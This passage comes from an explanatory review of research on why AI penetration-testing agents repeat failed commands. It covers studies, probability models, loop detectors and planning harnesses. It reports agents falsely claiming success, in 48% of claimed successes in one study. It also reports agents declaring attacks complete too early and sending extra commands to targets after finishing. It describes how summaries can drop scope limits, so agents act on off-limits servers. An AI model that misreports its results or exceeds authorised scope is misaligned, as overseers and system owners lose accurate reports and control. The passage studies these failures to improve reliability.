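| EnIGMA, GPT-5.1 | 48 | 31 | 64.6% | 52% |

Across the three systems, the average rate among failed runs fell from 70% with GPT-4.1 to 63% with GPT-5.1. The rate fell sharply for PentestAgent and less for EnIGMA, but rose sharply for PentestGPT.

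Task difficulty may explain part of the rise, but not all of it. A better model fails on fewer and presumably harder tasks, which may produce more repetition. But PentestGPT had 11 fewer failed runs with GPT-5.1 and still had eight more with repeated mistakes. Even if all four of its successful GPT-4.1 runs had contained a repeat, its rate across all runs would have been 55%, below the minimum of 62% with GPT-5.1. PentestAgent's rate across all runs fell from at least 68% to at most 58%. EnIGMA's may not have fallen, since it could be as high as 72% with GPT-5.1.

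One possible reason for the rise is that PentestGPT stopped too soon more often with GPT-4.1 than with the newer model. Misjudged success appeared in 32.1% of its failed runs with GPT-4.1 and 6.7% with the newer model. A run that ends early with a false claim of success has fewer turns in which to repeat anything. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the comparison of Models E and F, where the model that gave up sooner also repeated itself less.

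A stronger model did not reliably reduce repetition. The same change of model nearly halved the repetition rate among failed runs in one harness but raised it by more than half in another, so the rate depends on the combination of model and harness.

### A study with no loops

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), the largest set of repeated trials, ran four models 100 times each against the same practice machine and classed none of the 400 runs as stuck in a loop. This seems at first to contradict the evidence above. The machine had three weak services: a web shop open to database attacks, a remote login with an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone read a file of passwords. A run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three within 25 turns.

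| Model | Full success | Declared itself finished too early | Quit within three turns | Ran out of turns | Cut short by errors at the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 21 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 52 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

The method accounts for much of the absence of loops. Whenever three replies in a row began with the same 200 characters, Erdem's harness prompted the model to stop repeating itself and did not run the latest command. It also prompted the model to move on after three turns in the same phase of attacking a service. The harness therefore intervened at about the point where Seah and colleagues would have started counting repeats. The number of times these rules took effect would measure repetition better than the number of runs that ended in a loop.

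The classification also hid loops. Each run received one label, and "stuck in a loop" applied only if no earlier label fitted. A run that repeated itself until the 25-turn limit would therefore be counted among the 33 that ran out of turns.

Erdem also calculated a "self-correction rate", the share of timeouts and blocked commands after which the model issued a new command. Gemini scored 1.0, but this does not support Erdem's conclusion that it never repeated a failed approach. The measure ignores most kinds of failure, and a new command may be the old approach with a different option. Gemini's eight early exits suggest a weakness that the measure does not capture. In those runs, the machine was running but did not answer pings, so Nmap reported that it seemed to be down. Gemini then quit without trying the option that skips this initial check.

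GPT-4o-mini got stuck in PenTest2.0, where it proposed one command nine times, but it took 98 different paths in 100 runs in Erdem's study. These results differ less than they appear to, because the loop in PenTest2.0 occurred within a run, while Erdem compared runs with one another. Erdem's study also treats a path as a sequence of phases, such as scanning, then attacking the file server, then attacking the remote login. Two runs that wasted five turns on the same command would therefore count as different paths if they changed phase at different times.

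Still, the result strongly suggests that GPT-4o-mini could do more than repeat itself. It had three services to attack instead of one weakness that it had already exploited, it received the real output of its commands, and the harness interrupted it when it got stuck. Under those conditions it usually found something else to do. In 49 runs it kept issuing commands until it reached the limit, even though it had already exploited all three services. These runs count as successes, but the owner of a live system might object to the extra commands.

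An earlier draft of the paper reported that Claude had refused to continue in 42% of its runs. Erdem checked the complete logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were overload errors from Anthropic's servers. The harness had not retried after these errors, so 39 runs ended early.

### False reports of success

An agent can also ignore feedback by treating a failure as a success. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the 63 false reports of success made up 48% of the reported successes, 22% of the failed runs and 17.5% of all runs. A supervisor deciding whether to believe a claim of success needs the 48% figure.

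Errors of judgement were more common than false final reports. In 49.8% of the failed runs, the agent at some point applied the wrong test of success or accepted weak evidence. In one case, PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 sent an attack to a web server and received an error page. It had no output from any command on the target but carried on as though it could run commands there.

Erdem reports similar results. GPT-4o-mini declared itself finished in 28 runs and was wrong in 21 of them. Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model that runs on a local computer, most often failed by exploiting one or two services and then announcing that the attack was complete. Stopping early produces fewer repeated commands than looping does, but it could lead the system's owner to believe that the remaining services are safe.

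Asking a model to check the work may not solve this. In the system that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied, a separate call to the same model decided whether each step had worked. Another model then graded the explanations for caution on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations of failure scored 0.92 and explanations of success 0.70, so the checker seems more likely to have overstated successes than failures. No person verified these grades, and they don't measure how often the checker was wrong.

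### Are current models any better?

No research paper seems to have reported a repetition rate for penetration tests with late-2026 models such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, although the developers' own reports may include one. The rates above come from models that date from 2025 or earlier, or are anonymous. Current models are much more capable, so the 54% figure is not a reliable guide to their behavior. But the problem may persist, given what happened when PentestGPT moved to a newer model.

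The closest evidence comes from Lovelace and colleagues, who tested a new, autonomous version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved all three of their main practice machines, while an older version with the open model Kimi K2.5 never finished two of them. The improvement can't be attributed to any one cause, because both the model and the harness changed, and public solutions to all three machines may have been in the models' training data.

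Their definition of a stall would suit studies of current models. A run stalls if it ends without success after a sustained period in which the agent finds nothing new and tries nothing meaningfully different. Changing only a username, a path, a word list or an option does not count as different. The definition excludes runs that ended because of crashes, provider refusals or a turn limit that cut off progress, which avoids the confusion in Erdem's first draft.

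But when an agent solves every target, there are no failed runs to examine, so researchers can't calculate a rate like Yu and colleagues' 66.7%. They will have to count repeats in successful runs too, or use harder targets. On one harder target, a practice machine called Enigma, PentestGPT's maintainers saw a less obvious kind of repetition. The model that planned the test kept ordering more scans and inspections and never ordered an attack.

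## Why does an agent repeat a command that has failed?

On each turn, a language model chooses a command based on the text in its context, so it will repeat a failed command if that text still favours it. Experiments show that this can happen when the failure barely changes the context, when the model copies the failed command from its context, or when the harness loses the record of the attempt. Two other causes are plausible but have less direct evidence: early instructions lose influence, and vague error messages give the model nothing to correct. The controlled experiments used puzzles, arithmetic, programming and simulated office work, so applying their results to penetration tests is an inference.

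### Choosing a command by probability

A model writes a command one token at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Together, these token probabilities determine how likely each command is. If the chance of repeating a command is 0.8, and a failure adds too little to the context to change that, the model would issue the command for an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 turns in a row, counting the first attempt. About 13% of such runs (0.8^9) would last at least ten turns, the limit in PenTest2.0. If the failure instead lowered the chance to 0.2, the average would be 1.25 turns.

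Sampling temperature changes how strongly the harness favours the most probable option. At temperature *T*, the harness raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to a choice between the failed command (probability 0.8) and one alternative (0.2).

| Temperature | Chance of the same command | Expected series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Endless |
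| 0.5 | 94% | 17 turns |
| 1 | 80% | 5 turns |
| 2 | 67% | 3 turns |

Real systems apply the temperature to each token and not to whole commands, so only the direction of the effect carries over.

Gumaan tested the extreme case, in which the context does not change after a failure. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempted 24 simulated office tasks at temperature zero. When the context kept an ordinary record of its attempts, 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed attempt from the context, the figure rose to 80%. Deleting the attempt restored the context that had produced the failure, and at temperature zero the same context always gives the same output.

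Raising the temperature makes a model repeat itself less but doesn't help it find a better approach. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on competition mathematics problems. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same passage at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger ones, so the paper calls temperature a stopgap. In the joint testing exercise, a higher temperature also gave Model E more varied commands but lower scores.

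Pipis and colleagues also explain why a model might loop. Suppose that in the training data the correct next step follows 70% of the time and a return to the start follows 30% of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable single choice, even though the correct step was more common in training. They reproduced this effect by training small models on path-finding puzzles.

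Something similar may happen in a penetration test. Repeating a scan is easy, but an attack has many plausible variants that don't work. That would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that in four-fifths of failed runs the agent recognised the vulnerability but could not build the attack. Nobody seems to have tested the connection directly.

### Copying from the record

Keeping the failed command in the context can also lead the agent to repeat it, because a model tends to continue the pattern of the text so far. Gumaan gave six small models a choice of four calls and measured the probability of a particular wrong one. The average was 0.06 before the context contained a failed attempt at that call and 0.54 afterwards, even though the context included the error message.

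To find out why, Gumaan left the call in place and replaced the error with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The call with this neutral reply produced 83% of the increase, so the models were mostly copying the text of the call, and marking it as failed made little difference. In the two models that Gumaan tested for repeated failures, a call was typically about 28 times as probable after two failures as after one.

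These models were very small, and within each family the larger one copied less. A line through the results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan declines to predict where the effect ends.

Using a larger model does not completely solve the problem, at least for mistakes in general. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its last total, so earlier errors in the total did not count against it.

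With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers inserted more errors into the history. This is good evidence that the errors caused the decline, because the length of the history stayed the same and only the share of errors changed. But the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for task success had weakened the models' tendency to continue the context, or that the models worked out each turn afresh. Most leading models now reason before they act, so this effect may be much weaker in current agents than in those of 2024.

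Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. As the open models they studied wrote each token of a reply, they gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in their earlier replies, as if filling in a template. Attention patterns don't prove that copying caused a bad choice, but the researchers also found that periodically deleting all but the latest exchange raised GPT-4o-mini's average score over eight tasks from 64.6 to 71.1. The full history was still better on two of the eight, a set of household tasks and a shopping site.

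*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an attempt with *T* steps as succeeding with probability (1 − ε₀)^*T* from a clean context and (1 − ε₁)^*T* if the context contains a failed attempt, where ε₁ is the higher error rate per step. Gumaan reports that data from programming tasks suggest ε₁ is about seven times ε₀. If each step of a 20-step attempt normally fails 1% of the time, the chance of success would drop from 82% to 23% after one failure. Clearing the context would remove the failed attempt, but it can make matters worse when sampling supplies no variety, as the 80% repetition rate after deletion shows.

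### Losing the record

Long tests produce more output than a context window can hold, so harnesses shorten or summarise the history. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent repeats a call when the record of it is missing. They took 300 histories from an agent running Qwen3-8B and made two versions of each, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without. They sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

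This seems to contradict Gumaan's finding that a record makes repetition more likely. The results probably differ because of who chose the call. In Gumaan's test of probabilities, a program had written the wrong call, which the models would rarely have produced before seeing it. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had already chosen, so removing the record restored a context in which those calls were likely. When Gumaan let the model choose its own actions, deleting the record increased repetition too.

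Over whole tasks, Chen and colleagues counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens. That limit is very small by current standards, so the increase may differ in size for commercial agents. A missing record was not the only cause, since in about a quarter of the runs with summaries the agent repeated a call that its context still contained word for word.

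More recent models have trouble with summaries too. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. Repeated summarising made both models less consistent from run to run. They also took extra steps, apparently to rediscover what they had already known. Repeating a query to an app is harmless, but in a penetration test the extra steps are commands sent to someone's machines.

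A summariser has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each later summary works from the previous one and can only lose more information. If the first summary omits that port 8080 refused a connection, no later summary can restore it. The agent then has no record of its first attempt and has to try the port again to find out.

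Summaries can also omit conclusions that an agent has reached. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent first doubted that it could change a program's copy function from an extension, then worked out that it could. A summary left out that conclusion, and in many continuations of the run the agent decided that the change was impossible.

Summaries can also add false information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on an entry in a summary. No earlier output supported 22 of those entries, and another three contradicted the output. An agent that reads "the password works on the file server" in a summary has good reason to keep trying it. These results cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often such entries are harmless.

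Sometimes the repetition comes from the harness's code rather than a decision by the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one project, the program kept asking the model for a plan until it received one in a format it could read. The search may have missed other such loops.

### What penetration-testing agents lose

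Agents repeatedly lose information during penetration tests. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. The researchers divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to keeping access to a machine after breaking in. Agents could often handle individual stages, but between stages they lost track of credentials, login sessions, network routes and what they were authorised to do. In one benchmark in the review, the success rate over the whole sequence was 31%.

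Agents often had wrong information as well as missing information. They relied on outdated facts or assigned facts to the wrong machine or account. They also accepted plausible output as proof that an action had worked, and recovered badly from failed actions. The reviewers attribute most failures in lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to the next) to an outdated picture of the network. For example, an agent might keep using a route through a machine after its connection there had closed. Every command sent that way would fail, however the agent changed it.

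This supports the idea that lost or outdated records cause repetition in penetration tests, but does not prove it. The review combines studies with different agents and targets and, at least in Markovic's account, does not give a rate of repeated commands or isolate their cause. The failures are also not inevitable, since one research system, Incalmo, reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best alternative did so in three.

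### Why instructions lose force

The instruction not to repeat a command is usually in the system prompt, at the start of the context, and every turn adds more text after it. Wan and colleagues found that as the context grew, their models gave less attention to the system prompt and more to their own earlier replies. Deleting old exchanges partly reversed this. A model can still follow a rule to which it gives little attention, so these results do not show that agents break rules because their attention to them fades. The study measured attention in the final layer of each model and did not test whether the models followed particular rules.

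Context length can't be the whole explanation, because the same instruction can fail in a short context. Gumaan added a rule against repeating failed calls to prompts of only about 650 tokens. The rule did not measurably change the probability of repeating the call. When the agent chose its own actions, exact repeats fell from 31% to 24% of failed actions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 24 tasks. The success rate rose from 42% to 58%, but Gumaan could not identify why. The rule may have made the model more careful in general without stopping it from copying failed calls.

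Instructions can also conflict. PenTest2.0's prompt prohibited repeating commands but asked for a corrected version of a faulty command. After an error as vague as "[SSH Error]", a model can change one option, call the result a correction and arguably comply with both rules. This conflict may have contributed to the loop, but that is a guess, since Al-Sinani and Mitchell did not report a test with either rule removed.

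Summarising can remove an instruction altogether. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one method of summarising may keep an agent's goals but drop its constraints. In a penetration test, the summarised context might still include the goal of reaching the company's database but no longer list the payroll server as off limits. The agent would then appear to ignore a restriction that was no longer in the model's context. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, argue that scope limits can't depend on the prompt, because even an intact prompt can't block an action.

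### Errors that do not identify the fault

A useful error narrows down what to try next. "Permission denied", for example, suggests trying a different account. A timeout can mean that the machine is switched off, a firewall is silently discarding traffic, the command is slow or the connection is broken on the tester's side. Empty output is even more ambiguous. Many Unix commands print nothing when they succeed, a file search prints nothing when it finds nothing, and a harness may lose output that a command did print.

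The one direct test gives only limited support to the idea that vague error messages cause repetition. Gumaan shortened the error message to the bare name of the error, then tried a long version that included a hint about the correct call. Neither version measurably changed the probability that the model would repeat the failed call exactly. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as some software does, made repetition somewhat more likely. The models were tiny, and the test measured whether they avoided the failed call, not whether they found a better one. A capable model probably gains much more from a clear error message, but that is an inference.

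Agents also repeat actions when nothing in their environment is broken. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collected runs on practice websites in which agents based on models such as GPT-4o-mini repeated an action. The researchers checked by hand that the websites had not malfunctioned. In some cases, the agent issued the same invalid action again, and nothing in its written reasoning showed that it was aware of the earlier attempt.

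### Loops and failure in a puzzle box

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, May 2026) shows how an agent can get stuck even when its feedback is accurate. The agent is given a puzzle box with four moving parts, each of which has two positions and may be locked by the others. It chooses a part to move and has to work out the hidden locking pattern within 20 steps. If the part is locked, nothing moves, and the agent gets the same description of the box as before.

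In a simulated version, GPT-4o solved the box in 23% of trials when it received accurate results. The researchers then reversed the reported result of each move with a set probability, from 10% to 60%. Success rose to about 2.85 times the original rate when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again beyond that. Loops, defined as sequences of at least three moves that occurred twice or more in a trial, followed the opposite pattern. Around 80% of trials contained one when the reports were accurate, and the figure was about 26% lower when 40% were false.

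The false reports may have helped by making the context different each time. This could also explain why false information did not help PenTest2.0, where the harness gave the model the same false error on every turn.

Across the trials, loops and success had a correlation of *r* = −0.69, where −1 would mean that success fell in a straight line as loops became more common and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring −0.69 gives 0.48, so loops statistically account for roughly half of the variation in success.

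Loops may not have caused the failures. Repeated moves use up the 20 steps, so they could well prevent success. But unsuccessful trials also last longer, as failed runs did in the joint testing exercise, which gives the agent more chances to repeat moves. A wrong idea about the locking pattern could also cause both the repeated moves and the failure. The random reversals show that false reports changed the success rate, but not that they did so by reducing loops. Zenkri and Brock call loops only a candidate explanation, and they note that their models, GPT-4o and o1, are no longer state of the art.

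Chen and colleagues found a similar association in newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. To learn how much looping contributes to failure, researchers have to reduce the loops and see whether success improves. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops therefore seem to cause some failures, mainly in models that can use the turns saved by not looping, though the training may have improved the larger model in other ways.

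### When repeating a command is right

Running the same command again makes sense if the failure was temporary or something relevant has changed. A connection may drop on an unstable network, or a web server may need a minute to restart. If an attack failed because the tester's machine was not listening for a connection, the agent should rerun it unchanged once the machine is listening. A harness that banned every identical command would block the retry in all three cases. Chen and colleagues found that 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned new information, so even in their tests a ban would have blocked some potentially useful calls.

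However, the chance that a retry will work falls quickly with each failure. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be temporary or permanent, and each attempt during a temporary fault has a 50% chance of working. After *n* failures, the probability that the fault is temporary is 0.5^*n* / (0.5^*n* + 1). The next attempt's chance of success is half that, or 17% after one failure, 10% after two, 6% after three and 0.2% after eight. On these assumptions, one or two retries are reasonable, but a ninth attempt will almost certainly fail.

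The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is wrong when a service is restarting. Five attempts in five seconds will probably all fail, while one attempt a minute later may succeed. An agent can therefore learn more from a single retry after a wait than from several immediate ones.

A harness can allow retries for some kinds of failure and not others. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents that search personal computers, reran a task after a timeout, an empty or unreadable answer, or a tool failure that blocked access to a file, but not after a wrong answer. A penetration-testing harness could similarly permit a retry after a dropped connection but not after the target had clearly rejected a password. Retrying after a timeout needs more care on a live target, because the command may have taken effect before the connection failed. If the command was meant to create an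 account, the agent should check whether the account exists before running it again.

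## What reduces repetition, and what remains?

Better records and automatic checks can make agents repeat themselves less, while planning and stronger models mostly help them complete more tasks. Reducing repetition may not improve task completion. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model to avoid loops, the loops nearly disappeared but the success rate barely changed. The table lists six remedies, starting with those that act before the model chooses a command.

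| Remedy | Fewer repeated commands? | More completed tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer feedback | Slightly, on one machine | No sign of it |
| A record kept outside the model | Yes, but measured outside penetration testing | Yes |
| A loop-detection rule | No separate test | No separate test |
| A component that compares new tasks with old ones | Yes | Only alongside other improvements |
| Explicit planning | Probably | Yes |
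| A stronger model | Sometimes | Yes |

The owner of a live network also wants fewer harmful actions, but the studies behind the table did not measure these.

### Clearer feedback

In PenTest2.0, a human hint about how to prove root access was enough to get the model past the harness's mistake. But Gumaan's very small models repeated failed calls about equally often with short and detailed error messages.

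*AutoPentester* (Ginige, Niroshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement from penetration testing. The system uses separate model calls to plan the next step, write the commands and summarise the output. A results verifier reads each command with its output and rewrites the command if the output looks wrong. For example, if a firewall makes a machine look switched off, the verifier can add the Nmap option that skips the initial check.

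Ginige and colleagues added the verifier to a stripped-down version of the system and tested it on Lame, an easy practice machine. Incomplete or faulty commands fell from 0.43 to 0.13 per step, and repeated steps fell from 0.48 to 0.38 per step. The share of subtasks completed also fell, from 41.67% to 33.33%. Lame has only four subtasks, so over three runs the difference is one subtask in 12 and is probably due to chance.

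A verifier helps only if it can identify what went wrong. In *Auto-Pentester LLM Research*, Havard describes a simplified copy of AutoPentester that the security company NCC Group spent six weeks building and testing with small models. In the log of its best trial, the model wrote a paragraph of English instead of a command. The harness apparently treated the first line as a file name and returned "File not found error". The verifier, which was meant to fix errors, returned the paragraph unchanged, so the harness tried it again and got the same error. The summariser then reported that a required file was missing, so the planner never received the real cause.

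### Records outside the model

Chen and colleagues found that an agent is far more likely to repeat a call when its context has lost the record of it. A harness can preserve the record by storing it in a file or database and adding the relevant parts to each new context. AutoPentester does this with its task tree because the planning model tended to lose the tree in long runs.

In penetration testing, the evidence for better records concerns completed tasks. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) added five functions, one at a time, to PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, three GPT-4 systems that each divide the work among several parts. Without the additions, the systems completed 41.2%, 25.9% and 52.1% of subtasks respectively. The table gives the gain from each function in percentage points.

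| Added function | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory of earlier results | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages between the parts | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks on whether a tool is needed | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Revising the plan after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring of live events | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Each of the five functions raised completion in every system. Huang and colleagues argue that four of them should also reduce looping, but they do not report how much any of them did. Shared memory and messages should prevent repeated scans and login attempts, tool checks should stop finished tasks from being repeated, and replanning should let the agent abandon a failed plan. The fifth function, live monitoring, was meant to help with intercepting network traffic, which every system had failed to do.

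They also estimated that 68% of looping and repetition came from prompts with no explicit stopping condition, 22% from parts of the system that did not share information, and 10% from the model's tendency to choose "safe" steps. If these estimates are right, a stopping rule would address most of the problem, and a better record would address only about a fifth of it.

But Huang and colleagues' failure table lists "stuck in loop" only for AutoAttacker, where it accounts for 50% of failures, and gives 0% for PentestGPT. Ginige and colleagues counted about two repeated steps per machine for PentestGPT. Both results can be right if PentestGPT repeated steps but eventually moved on, so Huang and colleagues probably used "loop" to mean more severe repetition.

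GPT-4 used as an ordinary chatbot completed 72.7% of the subtasks, slightly more than the best of the extended systems, PenHeal with replanning, at 72.4%. Some of the added functions may therefore have fixed problems caused by dividing the work among parts that must exchange messages, which is unnecessary in a single conversation.

### A loop detector, step by step

A harness can also catch a repeated command after the model proposes it and before it reaches the target. Erdem's harness did this crudely, by comparing the openings of the model's replies. A more careful procedure has five steps.

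1. Normalise the command. Ignore differences that should not affect the result, such as spacing or the order of options. Keep the target, port, account and anything else that might matter.
2. Compare it with the harness's record of earlier commands, their results and the conditions at the time. If nothing matches, run the command.
3. If an earlier command matches, look for a reason to retry, such as a temporary failure or a newly found password. Allow one retry after a temporary failure, with a pause first.
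4. If there is no such reason, block the command. Tell the model on which turn it made the earlier attempt and what the result was, and require a different approach.
5. If the next proposal is another unjustified repeat, pause the run and call a person.

Suppose an agent is trying to read an administrator's page on the laboratory machine at 192.0.2.10. The harness reduces each web request to its type, address, port and login details.

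| Turn | Proposed command | What the harness does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `curl http://192.0.2.10/admin` | Finds no match and runs it | Timeout |
| 2 | `curl -s http://192.0.2.10/admin` | Finds a match, but a timeout may be temporary, so it waits 30 seconds and runs it | Access forbidden |
| 3 | `curl http://192.0.2.10:80/admin` | Finds a match with a clear refusal, so it blocks the command and asks for a new approach | Not run |
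| 4 | `wget -O - http://192.0.2.10/admin` | Finds another match, blocks it and calls a person, who suggests the file server | Not run |
| 5 | `curl ftp://192.0.2.10/` | Finds no match and runs it | A list of files |

The first four commands all request the same page. The option `-s` only hides the progress display, port 80 is the default for HTTP, and `wget` is another download program. Since no two commands are identical, a rule blocking only exact copies would have allowed them all. If the agent later finds a password in one of the files, a request for the administrator's page with that password will count as new.

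Turn 4 might be a false alarm, though, because curl and wget identify themselves differently and some sites accept one but refuse the other. The harness would also need separate rules for scanners, password tools and everything else the agent uses. Even then, it would miss an agent that tries the same wrong password on a different service.

### Comparing tasks instead of commands

AutoPentester tries to catch this broader kind of repetition by comparing planned steps before turning them into commands. Its repetition identifier describes each step by the service it attacks, the method and the tool. It converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier steps. Ginige and colleagues write that a "cosine similarity score" below 0.15 counts as a repeat, but they presumably mean cosine distance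 (1 minus the similarity), because similar texts have a high cosine similarity.

When the component finds a repeat, which suggests the agent may be stuck, it asks the operator whether to end the test, carry out steps by hand, type an instruction, or let the system try a different path. If the operator does not respond, the system tries a different path.

Ginige and colleagues compared AutoPentester with PentestGPT on ten practice machines, with three runs on each. AutoPentester used GPT-4-Turbo. Two of the researchers counted repeated steps by hand.

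| Average per machine | PentestGPT | AutoPentester |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| All steps | 11.23 | 9.46 |
| Subtasks completed | 47.18% | 59.92% |
| Human interactions | 15.36 | 1.13 |
| Minutes | 20.31 | 34.87 |

Repeated steps fell by 86%, and completion rose by about 13 percentage points. This comparison can't show that one caused the other, because AutoPentester also had a different planner, a reference collection and the results verifier. On two of the machines, Active and Pilgrimage, it repeated itself less than PentestGPT but completed fewer subtasks.

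In tests on the Lame machine, adding only the repetition identifier to the stripped-down system cut repeats from 0.48 to 0.05 per step but left completion unchanged at 41.67%. When the system already had the reference collection, adding the identifier raised completion from 50% to 91.67%, although 0.30 repeats per step remained. Plausibly, stopping a repeat frees a turn, but the agent needs new information to make use of it. These results come from one easy machine with 12 subtasks, so the increase from 50% to 91.67% is from 6 completed subtasks to 11.

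NCC Group's project did not test these results independently because it left out the repetition identifier. Havard explains that the identifier raised too many false alarms because it reacted to background information in a task's description as well as to the task itself. The team also removed the report writer and all requests for human help, used much smaller models, and replaced the practice machines with cryptography puzzles. It kept the planner, the command writer, the results verifier and the summariser.

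The simplified AutoPentester solved none of the puzzles. With Qwen3-8B it read the puzzle in 6% of 50 trials, and with Qwen3.5-9B in none of ten. A single agent with the same tools succeeded in 24% of trials with Qwen3-8B and 16% with Qwen3.5-9B. Havard concludes that a harness has to suit its model. That seems right, but the comparison favoured the single agent, because the team had spent a lot of time tuning its prompts and changed AutoPentester's original prompts as little as possible. These results don't contradict the reduction in loops that Ginige and colleagues measured.

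The false alarms are a more serious problem for the method, especially as agents improve. PentestGPT repeated about 19% of its steps in the AutoPentester study. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of repeats and wrongly flagged 10% of new steps would flag about 17 repeats and 8 new steps in every 100 steps, so about a third of its alarms would be false. If the agent repeated only 3% of its steps, nearly four-fifths of the alarms would be false, and a harness that blocked every flagged step would mostly block new ones.

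NCC Group's trials also had loops in which Qwen3.5-9B kept repeating its reasoning within a single reply. The team had to stop some trials by hand, one of them after several hours. Neither kind of detector would catch these loops, because the model had not proposed a command to compare. A limit on reply length would have ended them.

### Planning around difficult tasks

An agent may repeat itself because it has committed to a hopeless line of attack. Blocking individual commands does not address that cause. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or the knowledge to use it properly. For example, it might identify the right attack but write the command incorrectly.

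In the other 58%, the agent used its tools successfully but managed the task badly. It forgot something it had found (18% of all failures), committed too early to one attack (16%), kept investigating without attacking (12%), or completed separate stages without connecting them (12%).

The proportions varied with task length. Missing tools or knowledge explained 68% of failures in XBOW, a set of 104 web security tasks that usually take one to three steps. Poor management explained 79% in GOAD, a simulated company network of five Windows machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps. This may be why agents in Yu and colleagues' tasks, which each involved one known vulnerability, mostly recognised the vulnerability but failed to build the attack.

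Deng and colleagues argue that the management failures have a common cause: the agent can't judge how hard a line of attack is while it is working on it. They built PentestGPT v2 to supply that judgement. For each branch of the attack, the harness calculates a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open branches. *E* is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for speculation to 1 for a working password or exploit. *C* is the share of the context window already in use, and *S* is the success rate on that branch so far. The system attacks if the score is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. Between those values, the model decides. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the system abandons the branch, but it reconsiders if it later finds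 a password that might help.

For example, a branch might have the longest expected route (*H* = 1), plausible evidence (*E* = 0.5) and 40% of the context in use. If the success rate is smoothed in the usual way, as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 after three failures. The difficulty score rises only from 0.63 to 0.69, so failures alone would not close the branch. Failures have a larger effect on a second score, which measures how promising the branch looks. Each failure multiplies that score by 0.7 and adds 0.03, so a branch that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.34 after three failures, and the system then tends to choose other branches.

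Deng and colleagues added the parts of the system one after another, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Configuration | XBOW tasks completed | Practice machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD machines taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
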